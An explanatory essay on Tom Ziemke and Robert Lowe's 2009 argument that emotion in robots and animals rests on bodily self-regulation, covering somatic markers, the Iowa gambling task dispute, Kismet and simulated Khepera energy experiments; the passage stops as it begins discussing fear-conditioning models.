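# Tom Ziemke and Robert Lowe on emotion in embodied cognitive architectures

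## What Ziemke and Lowe argued in 2009, and why

Tom Ziemke and Robert Lowe are cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of Skövde in Sweden in the late 2000s, where they studied minds by building and simulating robots. Their paper *On the Role of Emotion in Embodied Cognitive Architectures* (2009) appeared in the first volume of *Cognitive Computation*. They argued that emotion arises from the processes by which a body maintains itself, and that robots could use the same kind of mechanisms. Ziemke has been Professor of Cognitive Systems at Linköping University since 2016.

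Ziemke and Lowe make three claims about emotion. The first is that it is closely connected with embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world as well as on the brain. The second is that it is based on homeostasis, the process of keeping bodily variables such as temperature or blood sugar within the range needed for survival. The third is that it organizes behaviour and thought, because states that carry value for an agent, such as hunger or fear, change how it perceives, learns or chooses actions. They call this effect affective modulation and consider it "useful" in both brains and robots.

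Ziemke and Lowe themselves put "useful" in inverted commas, and the word is weaker than "necessary". A single capable robot without emotion would show that emotion isn't necessary for intelligent behaviour, but emotion could still be useful however many such robots existed. To test whether it is useful, a researcher has to give two controllers the same task, one with affective modulation and one without, and see whether the first does better.

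### Bodies, architectures and set points

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) defines cognition as embodied when parts of the body beyond the brain play a significant causal or physically constitutive role in it, meaning that bodily processes either influence thinking or are part of it. A standard example is a small wheeled robot that Lund, Webb and Hallam built in the 1990s to model how crickets move towards a calling song. Ziemke (2003) points out in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* that the robot's only physical resemblance to a cricket was the distance between its two microphones, which matched the distance between a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to some sound frequencies and not others.

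A cognitive architecture is a design for how the parts of a mind or a robot controller fit together. Stapleton (2013), in *Steps to a "Properly Embodied" cognitive science*, describes one that David Vernon drew up in 2010 for the iCub, a humanoid robot meant to develop roughly as a toddler does. The architecture has components for attention, gaze, reaching and grasping, locomotion, memory and the robot's affective state. The affective state feeds directly only into the selection of actions, but from there it can affect most of the system. Its influence spreads first to the memory of how to do things, then to gaze control and the memory of past events.

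Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, describe homeostasis in terms of control theory. A mechanism senses how far a variable has strayed from a desired value, the set point, and feeds that error back to correct it. Suppose a person with a set point of 37.0 °C has cooled to 36.4 °C in a cold room, an error of 0.6 °C. If shivering and the narrowing of blood vessels in the skin together halve the remaining error every ten minutes (an invented rate), the temperature is 36.7 °C after ten minutes, 36.85 °C after twenty and about 36.93 °C after thirty, and the response weakens as the error shrinks.

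In a robot, the variable might be battery charge, with a lower limit of 20 per cent. No internal reflex can restore the charge, so the robot has to stop what it is doing and drive to a charger. Its internal state then determines its behaviour. Much of the 2009 argument depends on this step from regulation to behaviour.

Ziemke and Lowe did not think simple error correction explains all bodily regulation. In a note, they say that some bodily states unfold over longer periods than a narrow feedback loop easily captures. For the more complex processes, they mention the term allostasis, which means regulation that predicts a need and adjusts the body before an error arises. They add that researchers disagreed about whether allostasis was a form of homeostasis or something different, but they do not settle the question.

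### The missing inside of the robot

By 2009, robotics researchers had been talking about bodies for two decades, but Ziemke thought most of them had neglected emotion and its basis in the regulation of the body. He argued this in the abstract of a 2008 talk, *Emotion in Cognitive Systems Architectures*. He also wrote that the field had set out, with the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, to build complete autonomous agents but had not done so, and that researchers had reduced embodiment to the interaction between sensors, motors and environment. In *Embodied anticipation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents*, Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke make the same complaint about the body's internal dynamics, which they say are "often neglected" because they are less visible than its outward activity. They trace interest in these dynamics to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who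 described in 1952 how an organism's need to keep its "essential variables" within limits could drive it to new behaviour.

Stapleton argues that in standard embodied cognitive science, the body counts only because it can carry out part of a computation. The cricket robot fits this description. Its microphone spacing matters because it reduces the processing needed, and a chip that filtered the sound equally well would have served the same purpose. The explanation doesn't depend on the robot being a body with needs and a condition of its own.

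Part of the problem was that "embodiment" had no agreed meaning. In *Embodied AI as Science*, a 2004 chapter, Ziemke remarked that researchers in embodied AI hardly ever discussed which conception of embodied cognition they were committed to. He had already sorted the conceptions in use into six kinds in his 2003 paper.

| Notion of embodiment | What it requires | Example or consequence |
|---|---|---|
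| Structural coupling | The system and its environment can disturb each other | A granite outcrop in the Antarctic qualifies: wind acts on it, and it alters the flow of air |
| Historical | The present coupling results from a history of interaction | Living things qualify; on one account, so might a program that organized itself |
| Physical | A physical body | Software agents drop out, but chairs and tables stay in |
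| Organismoid | A body with some of the form or the senses and movements of a living one | The cricket robot; humanoid robots such as MIT's Cog |
| Organismic | A living body | Only organisms, with the technology of 2003 |
| Social | Postures, movements and facial expressions that play a part in dealings with others | Cuts across the other five, since it concerns what bodies do in company |

Ziemke had worked on the organismic notion himself, and it poses difficulties for a roboticist. It goes back to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that a living system continually produces its own components, a process they called autopoiesis. An organism grows and maintains itself, whereas people build a car or a robot from ready-made parts and repair it when it breaks. If cognition requires a body that maintains itself in this way, no existing robot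 has cognition, however well it learns. Ziemke accepted in 2003 that learning and artificial evolution could not put such autonomy into a machine from outside, though he did not rule out future artefacts made of self-repairing materials. He also saw a weakness in the notion, which applies to every living thing, including bacteria, and so does not explain what is special about human or animal thought.

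A more workable proposal came from Domenico Parisi, who called for an "internal robotics" in 2004 and restated the idea in *The other half of the embodied mind* (2011). He describes existing robotics as external because it reproduces an organism's outward shape, its sensors and limbs, and the interaction between its brain and its surroundings. Internal robotics would model how a controller interacts with what is inside the body, such as organs and energy stores. Parisi thinks emotion belongs to this second kind of interaction, and that roboticists who leave it out can model only the cognitive half of a mind. Ziemke took up the suggestion early. In *Emotions as a bridge to the environment*, Herrera Pérez, Moffat and Ziemke (2006) treated physiological states as variables that track how much a situation matters to the agent, and showed in a simple simulation that a neural controller could organize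 itself to exploit them.

Parisi's own later simulations show one way to test usefulness. He and his colleagues evolved two populations of simulated robots that had to find food and escape an occasional predator. One population had an extra "emotional circuit" in its neural network, a few units that took input from the predator sensors, became active only above a threshold and could stay active after the input had gone. Those robots lived longer because they stopped looking for food and fled sooner. This is decent evidence that a persistent signal helps a controller switch between motives. It is weaker evidence about homeostasis, since the circuit in the predator task ran from outward-facing sensors to behaviour with no simulated organ in between. Other versions added sensors for hunger, thirst or damage, and the circuit improved performance in those too. Parisi grants that in animals the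 corresponding signals pass through the heart, gut and hormones and back.

Ziemke (2008), in *On the role of emotion in biological and robotic autonomy*, combined the two lines of research a year before the paper with Lowe. In robotics, "autonomy" usually means that a machine works without human control, while in biology it means that a system makes and maintains itself. According to a 2008 summary on Paul Baxter's blog, Ziemke conceded that no current robot was autonomous in the biological sense, but argued that robots could still serve as models of autonomy because the importance of self-production was unsettled. It might not be sufficient for cognition, which also seems to need interaction with a world, and nobody had established that it is necessary for a self or for consciousness. But robots' sensors and motors were not linked to any equivalent of homeostasis. Many robots did have "emotion"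 or "value" systems, but these were usually variables chosen by their designers and not based on any bodily process.

Ziemke and Lowe keep to this middle position in their 2009 paper. They call approaches that influenced them enactive, and explain that they use the word broadly, for any view that grounds cognition in self-maintenance, without a specific commitment to autopoiesis. Under this broad definition, a robot that manages its own energy can count as a partial model of an emotional organism, although it is not alive. For the biology, they draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who ranks emotions among the higher levels of the body's self-regulation.

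### The ICEA project

The European Commission funded the work through the Integrating Cognition, Emotion and Autonomy (ICEA) project, under its Sixth Framework Programme for research. The project page *ICEA*, from the Italian research institute ISTC-CNR, dates the project from 31 December 2005 to 30 December 2009 and lists partners in Paris, Sheffield, Bristol, Lausanne, Budapest and Madrid. The coordinator was in Skövde. The project used "autonomy" to mean bodily regulation and self-maintenance, and aimed to combine these with emotion and cognition in a single architecture.

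Its hypothesis had two parts of unequal strength: that emotional and regulatory mechanisms play a "crucial role" in the higher thought of living creatures, and that engineers can "usefully" integrate models of those mechanisms into artificial systems, which would then take account of energy and self-preservation in what they do. A critic could accept the first part and doubt the second, since animals may rely on their bodies to think only because evolution had nothing else to build on.

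The model animal was the rat, chosen for the large scientific literature on the species, according to the project's description on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects. The partners planned experiments on real rats alongside computer models at several levels of detail. They also planned two shared platforms: ICEAbot, a rat-like robot with several senses, and ICEAsim, a three-dimensional simulator that other researchers could use free of charge. With the simulator they hoped to go beyond the rat, to abstraction, imagination, planning and feelings. The project was meant to do more than copy a rat brain. Sanz, Hernández and colleagues in the Madrid group wrote in *Emotion and Metacontrol* that they wanted to extract general designs from it, particularly for how emotion and cognition work together. For Ziemke, a crucial question was how low-level bodily mechanisms in a layered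 architecture can modulate higher-level processing through emotion. When the 2009 paper came out, in the project's last year, he and Lowe still described their own architecture as work in progress.

### Emotion for the robot and emotion for its audience

Kismet, the best-known emotional robot of the time, displayed emotion to influence people. Cynthia Breazeal built it at MIT as a mechanical head, and 15 of its 21 degrees of freedom moved facial features such as the eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. Breazeal (2003) explains in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* that when Kismet had gone without a toy for a long time, its face turned sorrowful to make a person pay attention to it. Stapleton cites Kismet as an example of robots that detect and display emotion in order to appeal to people. Parisi says that expressive robots in general do not really have emotions. By contrast, the mechanisms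 that interested Ziemke and Lowe would change what a robot noticed, learned and did even with nobody watching.

The contrast is real, but Kismet belongs partly on each side. Breazeal also gave the robot three "drives", for company, toys and rest, modelled on homeostasis. Each drive had an under-stimulated range, an overwhelmed range and a satisfactory range between them. If a person came too close or moved too fast, the social drive left its middle range and the robot tended to avoid face-to-face contact. The drives and emotions therefore guided Kismet's behaviour as well as its facial expressions.

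Kismet differs from the 2009 proposal in where its values come from. None of Kismet's three drives tracked electrical power or wear. Breazeal also assigned by hand the numbers the system used to rate how good or bad an event was. On a scale from −1250 to +1250, a threatening toy might score 1200 for arousal, −1000 for pleasantness and −1000 for approachability. Ziemke and Lowe's claim about homeostasis implies that such values should come from the regulation of the robot's own body.

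## How regulating the body produces emotion and guides thought

Montebelli and colleagues describe the levels of bodily regulation that Damasio set out in 2003. The lowest level consists of metabolism, simple reflexes and the immune system. The next levels are behaviours linked to pain and pleasure, such as protecting an injured limb, and then drives such as hunger, thirst, curiosity and sex. Above these are emotions proper, such as joy, sorrow and fear. They are responses to things, present or imagined, that matter to the organism because of its species' evolution or its own past. The last level consists of feelings. A feeling is the perception of the body's state during an emotion, together with the accompanying change in thinking.

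Montebelli and colleagues imagine a caveman who is picking berries when a hungry dinosaur appears. They chose an animal that no human ever met so that the danger would be new to him. Before it arrives, his metabolism supplies his muscles with energy, he nurses a hand pricked by a thorn, and hunger keeps him at the bush. The animal's noise makes him start, which is a reflex. Fear follows. His heart speeds up, his muscles tense, and he drops the berries and runs. His brain registers these bodily changes and the narrowing of his thoughts to escape, and he feels afraid.

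The levels work at the same time, and the higher ones act through the lower ones. For example, fear changes the caveman's metabolism and overrides his hunger. Fear is still a form of regulation, because it moves his body away from something that would kill him and so end all other regulation.

In this account, the bodily reaction comes before the feeling. The psychologist William James proposed the same order in 1890, when he wrote that we are afraid because we tremble. But as Lowe and Ziemke (2011) point out in *The feeling of action tendencies*, if emotion only follows action, it is hard to see how it could help us make a decision. Damasio answers that the brain learns from past reactions and reproduces them when a similar choice comes up.

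### Somatic markers

Damasio began with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) reports that they had normal intelligence, memory, language and logic but planned their days badly, chose unsuitable friends and lost money. They also showed little emotion in situations that would normally provoke it. Since nothing else in their test results explained the bad decisions, Damasio suspected that the loss of emotion had contributed to them.

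The somatic marker hypothesis is Damasio's account of what the patients had lost. Suppose a woman once lent money to a charming acquaintance, and her stomach sank when she realised he would never repay it. On Damasio's view, her ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state it produced. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, she recalls the relevant facts, and the link brings back an approximation of the old state. This state accompanies the thought of lending and marks that option as bad. It works as an alarm if she notices it, but it can also bias her choice without her noticing, perhaps by changing the release of a brain chemical such as dopamine.

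Markers quickly rule some options in or out, leaving fewer to compare by reasoning. Without them, Damasio argues, the options look almost equal, and a person has to work through them all by logic, which is slow and may neglect past experience.

The old bodily state can return in two ways. In the "body loop", the brain changes the heart, gut and muscles and then senses the result. In the "as-if body loop", the ventromedial cortex signals directly to the brain areas that map the body, which adopt the pattern a real bodily change would have produced. Damasio thinks the body loop came first in evolution and in each person's development, but that the as-if loop may now be more common. According to Lowe and Ziemke, the body loop operates when a situation is uncertain or a person has not yet learned what a stimulus means. Once the person has learned this, the as-if loop can produce a feeling without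 waiting for the slower changes in the body.

The as-if loop makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a researcher who finds no bodily response before a choice cannot rule out a simulated one. It also reduces the body's role at the moment of decision, though in Damasio's account the brain still has to learn from real bodily reactions first. A roboticist who overlooks this might conclude that a few software variables could replace the body.

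In an early test, Damasio's group measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat. They showed neutral pictures and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies, to healthy people, patients with ventromedial damage and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes. All three groups responded normally to a loud noise, but only the ventromedial patients failed to respond to the disturbing pictures. Their bodies could still react, but the meaning of a picture no longer triggered the reaction.

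### The Iowa gambling task

The main evidence about decisions comes from a card game that Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) introduced in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*. A player receives a $2,000 loan of play money and draws cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this in advance. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the original payoffs card by card. The totals over ten cards are as follows.

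| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The decks that pay more per card therefore lose an average of $25 a card, and the others gain $25. Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy people with the patient E.V.R. and others like him, four men and two women. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B at first, then moved to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the result. E.V.R. took the test four times over several months without improving, whereas healthy players got better with repetition.

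After a large penalty, the patients avoided the deck for a few turns, as healthy players did, but then they returned to it. In a variant with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the penalties influenced them more than the rewards. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad, rather than simply greedy for reward or indifferent to punishment.

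The researchers then recorded skin conductance during play. Healthy players began to show large responses in the four seconds or so before drawing from a bad deck, and these responses grew as the game went on. The patients showed none, although they responded normally when they lost money. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) adds that healthy players began showing these responses and choosing advantageously before they could say which strategy was best. Some patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The Iowa group inferred that unconscious bodily signals guide a choice before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without them.

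### How much the players knew

The 1997 study relied on two open questions. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, the researchers asked players what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such broad questions missed much of what players knew. They asked 20 students the original questions and reproduced the original behavioural results. They asked another 20 to rate each deck, name the one they would keep if they could have only one, and estimate its gains and losses.

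The researchers used these estimates to calculate what a player implicitly thought a deck was worth. For example, a player might say that deck A paid $100 a card and that five cards in ten carried a penalty, which averaged $250. That implies an average loss of $25 a card (100 − 5/10 × 250 = −25), which is correct.

Maia and McClelland also judged each choice by what the player had seen so far. Deck B has no penalty until near the end of its first ten cards. After eight cards it has paid $800 and cost nothing, so preferring it is sensible at that point. By this measure, most players could identify one of the two best decks at every interruption, including the first, and they reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Nearly all of those who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice.

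This undermines the claim that players choose well before they know why. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that it does not prove conscious knowledge guided the choices, because the same memories could separately influence what players said and what they chose. They did not measure skin conductance, but they cite an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had more variable payoffs. Players then showed larger skin conductance responses before choosing the good decks, which suggests that the original responses reflected uncertainty rather than a warning of loss.

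They explain the patients' failure by a difficulty with reversal, meaning trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. Decks A and B look best at first, so a player has to give up an early preference. Fellows and Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks had no early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. If they had lost a general ability to mark options as good or bad, they should have struggled with this version too.

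Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that their hypothesis concerns emotional signals and does not require players to be ignorant. They argued that it predicts that a patient may know which decks are bad and still choose them. They also asked why such patients show no response before a bad choice if knowledge alone produces the response. They thought that reversal requires a "stop" signal to give up the old choice, and that this signal is a somatic marker.

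In their rejoinder, Maia and McClelland (2005) reported that by card 50 at least 80 per cent of their players knew that C and D were the good decks. The Iowa group had found no statistically significant difference in skin responses before about that point. Players who know the best deck may also try others to learn more about them, so an imperfect choice need not mean that a marker is missing. The ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions, so it could help to reverse a choice without signals from the body. Maia and McClelland claimed only that no existing result required the hypothesis, not that they had disproved it.

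Later recordings have not supported the hypothesis. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured players' skin conductance and asked them what they knew every ten cards. The players did well, and most began to show partial knowledge around the twentieth card, but their skin conductance before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several more tests, using a game whose payoffs changed over time, that also failed to support the hypothesis.

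The patients still show that damage to one area of the brain can disrupt both emotional reactions and decisions while leaving much of the intellect intact. The game gives much weaker support to the idea that these reactions cause good decisions. This dispute directly affects Lowe and Ziemke's work because they later modelled the game.

### Fear circuits and brain chemistry

The 2009 paper also cites brain research that does not depend on the gambling task. Joseph LeDoux studied how the brain detects danger, and Damasio cites his group's work on a direct connection from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, to the amygdala, which helps trigger fear. A sudden noise can therefore start a bodily reaction without its signal first passing through the cortex. The cortex takes longer to work out what made the noise, and can strengthen or calm the reaction. This suggests that a robot designer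 could combine a fast, crude response to danger with a slower, more accurate one.

Jaak Panksepp argued that mammals inherit a small set of basic emotional systems, and in his 1998 book *Affective Neuroscience* he named seven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. Lowe and Ziemke group him with theorists who treat emotions as built-in programs, each with its own pattern of bodily activity. They report the objection that the evidence for such distinct patterns is weak, even for the most basic emotions. On a rival view, emotions grow out of two broader systems, one for approaching things and one for avoiding them, and the situation determines the particular action. A robot built on this view could start with two circuits rather than the several specialised ones it would have on Panksepp's.

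Jean-Marc Fellous and Ann Kelley studied neuromodulators, chemicals that a few small groups of cells release across large parts of the brain. Fellous suggested in 1999 that emotional states are based largely on these chemicals. Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions* (2004), summarise Kelley's account of three systems. Dopamine contributes to motivation, processing rewards and holding information in memory. Serotonin affects aggression, mood and sleep. Opioids relieve pain, and drugs that imitate them reduce the distress of young animals separated from their mothers. One chemical can alter many circuits at once, for milliseconds to hours, depending on the receptors on each cell.

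Neuromodulation is the clearest biological model for what Ziemke and Lowe call affective modulation. A neuromodulator carries little detail, but it changes how the cells that receive it handle other signals. Arbib and Fellous compare it to a scream, which strongly affects people who hear it even though they can't tell from it what is wrong. They warn that animal chemistry differs greatly from how machines work, so they look for functions that a robot could perform by other means.

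In a 2008 review, Luiz Pessoa questioned the division between emotion and cognition, arguing that complex behaviour depends on networks whose parts are not specifically emotional or cognitive. In *Proper Embodiment*, Stapleton (2011) makes a similar criticism of Damasio, whose theory still treats emotion and reason as separate faculties because it has one assisting the other. Pessoa (2017) concludes in *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?* that designers should merge emotion with every part of a robot's architecture. Vernon's 2010 design for the iCub did not go this far, since the affective state fed directly only into the choice of actions. Merging makes the effect of emotion harder to test, because an experimenter can't simply switch off a separate emotion module and see whether the robot does worse.

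### Influence, help and need

The evidence is strongest for the claim that emotion influences thought. *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, an IBM report by Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), cites experiments in which psychologists changed people's emotional state and found effects on memory, perception and attention. Neuromodulators provide a physical mechanism for these effects.

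Whether emotion helps depends on the situation. Bechara and colleagues accepted in 2005 that emotions can lead to bad decisions, and that patients with ventromedial damage do better than healthy people on certain tasks. Arbib and Fellous give the example of anger in a traffic jam, where it achieves nothing. Anyone who claims that emotion is useful to a robot therefore has to specify the task.

The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman rejects the stronger claim that intelligence needs emotion. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), he argues that Damasio's reasoning from brain damage is flawed, because if an injury impairs both emotion and intelligence, the two may depend on a shared mechanism without either needing the other. Similarly, a power cut stops both the lights and the fridge, even though the fridge doesn't need the lights.

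Sloman describes how emotions could arise without anyone building them in. In 1981 he and Monica Croucher argued that an intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need ways to interrupt what it was doing. For example, a fast "alarm" system might detect danger and redirect everything else. Such a robot could enter states in which one process disrupts another, and Sloman counts many human emotions among these states. The robot needs the alarm system, but it does not need every disturbance that the system makes possible.

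He also thinks that many arguments that intelligence needs emotion rely on a vague use of the word. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, intelligent action obviously needs it, and no experiment is necessary to show this. But if it means only disruptive states, these often interfere with sensible decisions.

Alvarado and colleagues had already replied to earlier versions of this view. They accept that people's experience of emotion may come from perceiving the system's internal states, but argue that a mind needs a dedicated mechanism to produce those states. This mechanism would coordinate different layers of the system, help the system respond to new situations and let it acquire goals from experience. Without the mechanism, designers would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and write a response to each. Alvarado and colleagues add that good moods improve problem-solving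 and learning, and that alarms and conflicts do not explain this well.

This is a reasonable case for a signal that reaches the whole system, but Sloman's alarm already provides one, so part of the disagreement is about whether to call such a signal emotion. Alvarado and colleagues admit that a designer could call it something else, but reply that its function would be the same. Ziemke and Lowe raise a further question, which neither side settles, of whether the signal works better when it comes from regulating a body.

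## The robot architecture and the experiments around it

Ziemke and Lowe's architecture starts with the regulation of the body and builds emotion and thought on top of it. Vernon and colleagues gave the fullest description in 2015, looking back on two versions, one from 2008 and one from the 2009 paper. They begin with the fact that every living thing is easily damaged and runs down unless it takes in energy, so it constantly has to repair and supply itself. The internal processes that do this make up its constitutive organization. Its outward behaviour secures the conditions those processes need, such as food or a safe distance from a predator.

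Vernon and colleagues also explain that a noise or a patch of light has value for such an agent only because it supports or endangers the agent's survival. Affective states convey this value to the agent.

### The levels of the architecture

In the 2009 version, constitutive organization rises from reflexes to feelings through much the same levels as in Damasio's account. Each level has its own internal process, and behaviour becomes more complex at higher levels. Vernon and colleagues list four internal processes but only three kinds of behaviour. The two lists fit together as they did in the 2008 version, where metabolic regulation formed the core and the kinds of behaviour belonged to the levels above it.

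| Affective state | Internal process | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | Basic metabolism | None listed |
| Drives and motivations | Reactive links between sensing and movement | Approach and avoidance |
| Emotions proper | Associative learning and prediction | Sequences of actions |
| Feelings | Interoception and internal simulation | Multiple sequences of actions |

Associative learning is learning that one thing tends to go with another, such as a sound with an injury. Vernon and colleagues link this level to "somatic modulation", in which the body's state influences what the agent does. Interoception is sensing the body's internal condition, and internal simulation is trying out an action in the controller before performing it.

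In 2008, Morse, Lowe and Ziemke used two dimensions. The constitutive dimension rose from metabolism to judging whether a stimulus was good or bad, then to responding with a change in bodily state, and then to evaluating the content of the situation. At each step, the stimulus determined the response less directly. The second dimension contained the three kinds of behaviour, and perception and movement connected the two dimensions. The 2009 version has a single space of constitutive organization, which a researcher can view from the inside as regulation or from the outside as behaviour. The single space suits the argument better because it makes driving to a charger part of a robot's self-maintenance, not just a result of it.

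Suppose a warehouse robot has 25 per cent of its charge left, and the charger is at the other end of the building. At the lowest level, it cuts power to parts it isn't using. At the reactive level, it steers towards the charger's beacon and away from obstacles. Then it hears a forklift's warning beep. A forklift once hit it just after such a beep, so the sound now puts it into a state of alarm, and it stops, backs away and waits.

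At the top level, the robot senses its charge and simulates two routes. The direct route would use 5 per cent of a full charge but passes the forklift, while a safe detour would use 12 per cent. With 25 per cent left, the robot takes the detour and arrives with 13 per cent. With only 10 per cent left, it would run out of charge on the detour, so it has to wait for the forklift to leave or risk the direct route. The same beep leads to different behaviour because the robot's internal state differs.

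An ordinary route planner with a battery limit could make the same choice, but in this architecture the robot's internal state is also meant to affect how it reacts and what it learns. Vernon and colleagues call both versions schemas, which identify the main characteristics of an architecture without specifying in detail its parts or how they interact over time. A programmer would still have to decide how quickly the alarm fades, how to weigh a low battery against the risk of a collision, and what a feeling adds to a battery reading.

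The design method that accompanies the schemas, holistic-reductionism, focuses on how the parts depend on one another. Designers expect any separate modules to emerge from these dependencies and do not specify them at the start. A programmer therefore has even less to build from, and nobody could run the architecture as it stood. Lowe, Ziemke and their colleagues instead studied individual mechanisms in separate models and simulations.

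### A robot with a changing energy level

Two of these experiments appear in a short conference paper by Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke (2009), *Embodied anticipation for swift re-adaptation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents*. They are companion work rather than tests of the whole architecture. Versions of the first had already appeared in 2007 and 2008.

Both experiments simulated a Khepera, a small wheeled robot common in research. It moved around a square arena with two identical lights near the centre. An invisible charging area lay under one of the lights, which was chosen at random for each run. The robot had light sensors, distance sensors and a reading of its own energy, which fell steadily from full to zero. In the first experiment, entering the charging area refilled the robot's energy at once.

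The controller was a neural network with a single layer and no memory. In outline, it calculated the command for each wheel as

wheel command = f(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + vE + b)

where the s terms are the light and distance readings, E is the energy level, w₁, w₂ and v are weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f converts the total into a motor command. An evolutionary algorithm set the weights and biases. It tested a population of robots, rewarded them for every time step at which they still had energy, and produced the next generation from the best ones.

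Montebelli and colleagues then held the best robot's energy level fixed throughout each run. They tried 50 levels from empty to full, with ten runs at each. Between 0 and 0.4 of a full charge, the robot mostly explored, driving in wide loops from one light to the other. Between 0.7 and 1, it mostly circled a single light. At intermediate levels, it tended to combine the two patterns.

At 0.7, seven of the ten runs produced one type of local loop, two produced another and one produced a mixed pattern. The robot's starting position and random noise determined which pattern it settled into. With only ten runs at each level, the exact proportions mean little. The overall trend is more reliable because it rests on all 500 runs.

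In normal operation, energy and behaviour affect each other, so fixing the energy level was a good way to isolate energy's effect on behaviour. When E is fixed in the formula, vE is a constant added to the bias, so each energy level in effect turns the same network into a slightly different controller.

The pattern also suits the task. A robot circling the wrong light loses energy until it begins to explore, which takes it to the other light. Once it has recharged, it stays nearby. Its energy level gives it a crude record of the past, even though the network has no memory. If a full charge lasted 1,000 time steps (an invented figure), a reading of 0.4 would mean the robot had last recharged 600 steps earlier. Energy changed about ten times more slowly than the robot's ordinary interactions with its surroundings, and Montebelli and colleagues credit this difference in speed for the robot's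 ability to combine information over time.

The experiment tested how the robot's energy level, an internal variable, modulated its behaviour. This variable resembles hunger, which Damasio classes as a drive, and Montebelli and colleagues do not claim that the robot had emotions. They write that internal robotics alone cannot model emotion, because emotion also requires stimuli that have come to matter through a history of interaction between body and environment. Neither of their 2009 accounts compares this robot with one that had no energy reading, so the results show that energy changed the robot's behaviour but not how much this helped.

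### Anticipation through the body

In the second experiment, the charging area still supplied energy while the lights shone steadily, but it drained the robot's energy when the lights went dark at every third time step. Montebelli and colleagues compare this to a berry that changes colour as it ripens from poisonous to nourishing.

They compared two kinds of controller. The first was the simple network, whose weights and biases evolved again for the new task, starting either from the earlier population or from random values. The second kept the network from the first experiment unchanged and added several prediction networks with memory. These had already learned to predict the next sensor readings, and in the process one had specialised in steady light and another in flickering light. When the network specialised in flickering light was predicting best, a new energy mechanism replaced the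 usual one. The evolutionary algorithm adjusted only the rate at which energy fell under the new mechanism.

Robots with the second controller approached the charging area under steady light and quickly left it when the light flickered. Even a random search for the decay rate immediately produced robots that performed well. The simple network was much harder to evolve, and robots that used it tended to loop around both lights whatever their energy level, passing through the charging area under steady light and swinging slightly wider when the lights flickered.

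Montebelli and colleagues offer the second controller as a minimal version of their bodily-anticipation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a prediction can guide action indirectly, by disturbing the body as if the predicted event were already happening. The body's established reactions then produce suitable behaviour. The caveman facing the dinosaur would feel as if the animal were already tearing at his body, and this reaction would make him run. The robot's false energy drain corresponds to the imagined injury, and presumably triggers the exploratory behaviour that low energy produced in the first experiment.

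The advantage is that the agent can change one bodily variable that already influences all of its behaviour, instead of relearning every weight in its network. Montebelli and colleagues point to a similar substitution in wounded animals, which may stop feeling pain while they flee. The animal benefits because its brain overrides accurate information about its body.

They accepted that critics could call the model ad hoc, since they chose to override the energy mechanism and to make its decay rate the evolved parameter. They defended these choices as necessary in such a simple model and hoped to answer the objection with more realistic internal dynamics.

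Another weakness of the comparison is that the simple network had no memory, so on two steps out of three it could not tell flickering lights from steady ones. The other controller had prediction networks that identified the flicker. Its success may therefore have come from better information about the lights rather than from sending that information through the body. A fairer test would give a third robot the same prediction networks and let them act directly on the wheels, again with only one number to adjust. Montebelli and colleagues acknowledge that a direct route could exist alongside the bodily one, but they did not build it.

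They also consider whether a neural mechanism could replace the energy store. They answer that the combination of fast and slow processes matters, and that bodies contain many slow ones. This reply is sensible but weakens the case for the body, because if speed is what matters, a slowly changing unit inside the network should work as well as a battery.

This experiment comes closer to emotion than the first, because flickering light is a sign of something harmful and triggers a change in the robot's internal state. But the robot's designers decided that the flicker specialist would trigger the new energy mechanism, and evolution only tuned the result, so the robot did not learn this response from being harmed.

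### Fear conditioning and the gambling task

The group also modelled how an animal learns that a stimulus signals danger. In fear conditioning, a rat hears a tone shortly before a mild electric shock, and after several repetitions it reacts to the tone alone. Armony and colleagues had built a neural network model of this learning, based on LeDoux's two routes to the amygdala, one direct and one through the cortex. Lowe, Humphries and Ziemke (2009), in *The dual-route hypothesis*, rebuilt the model and altered its parts to see which mattered.

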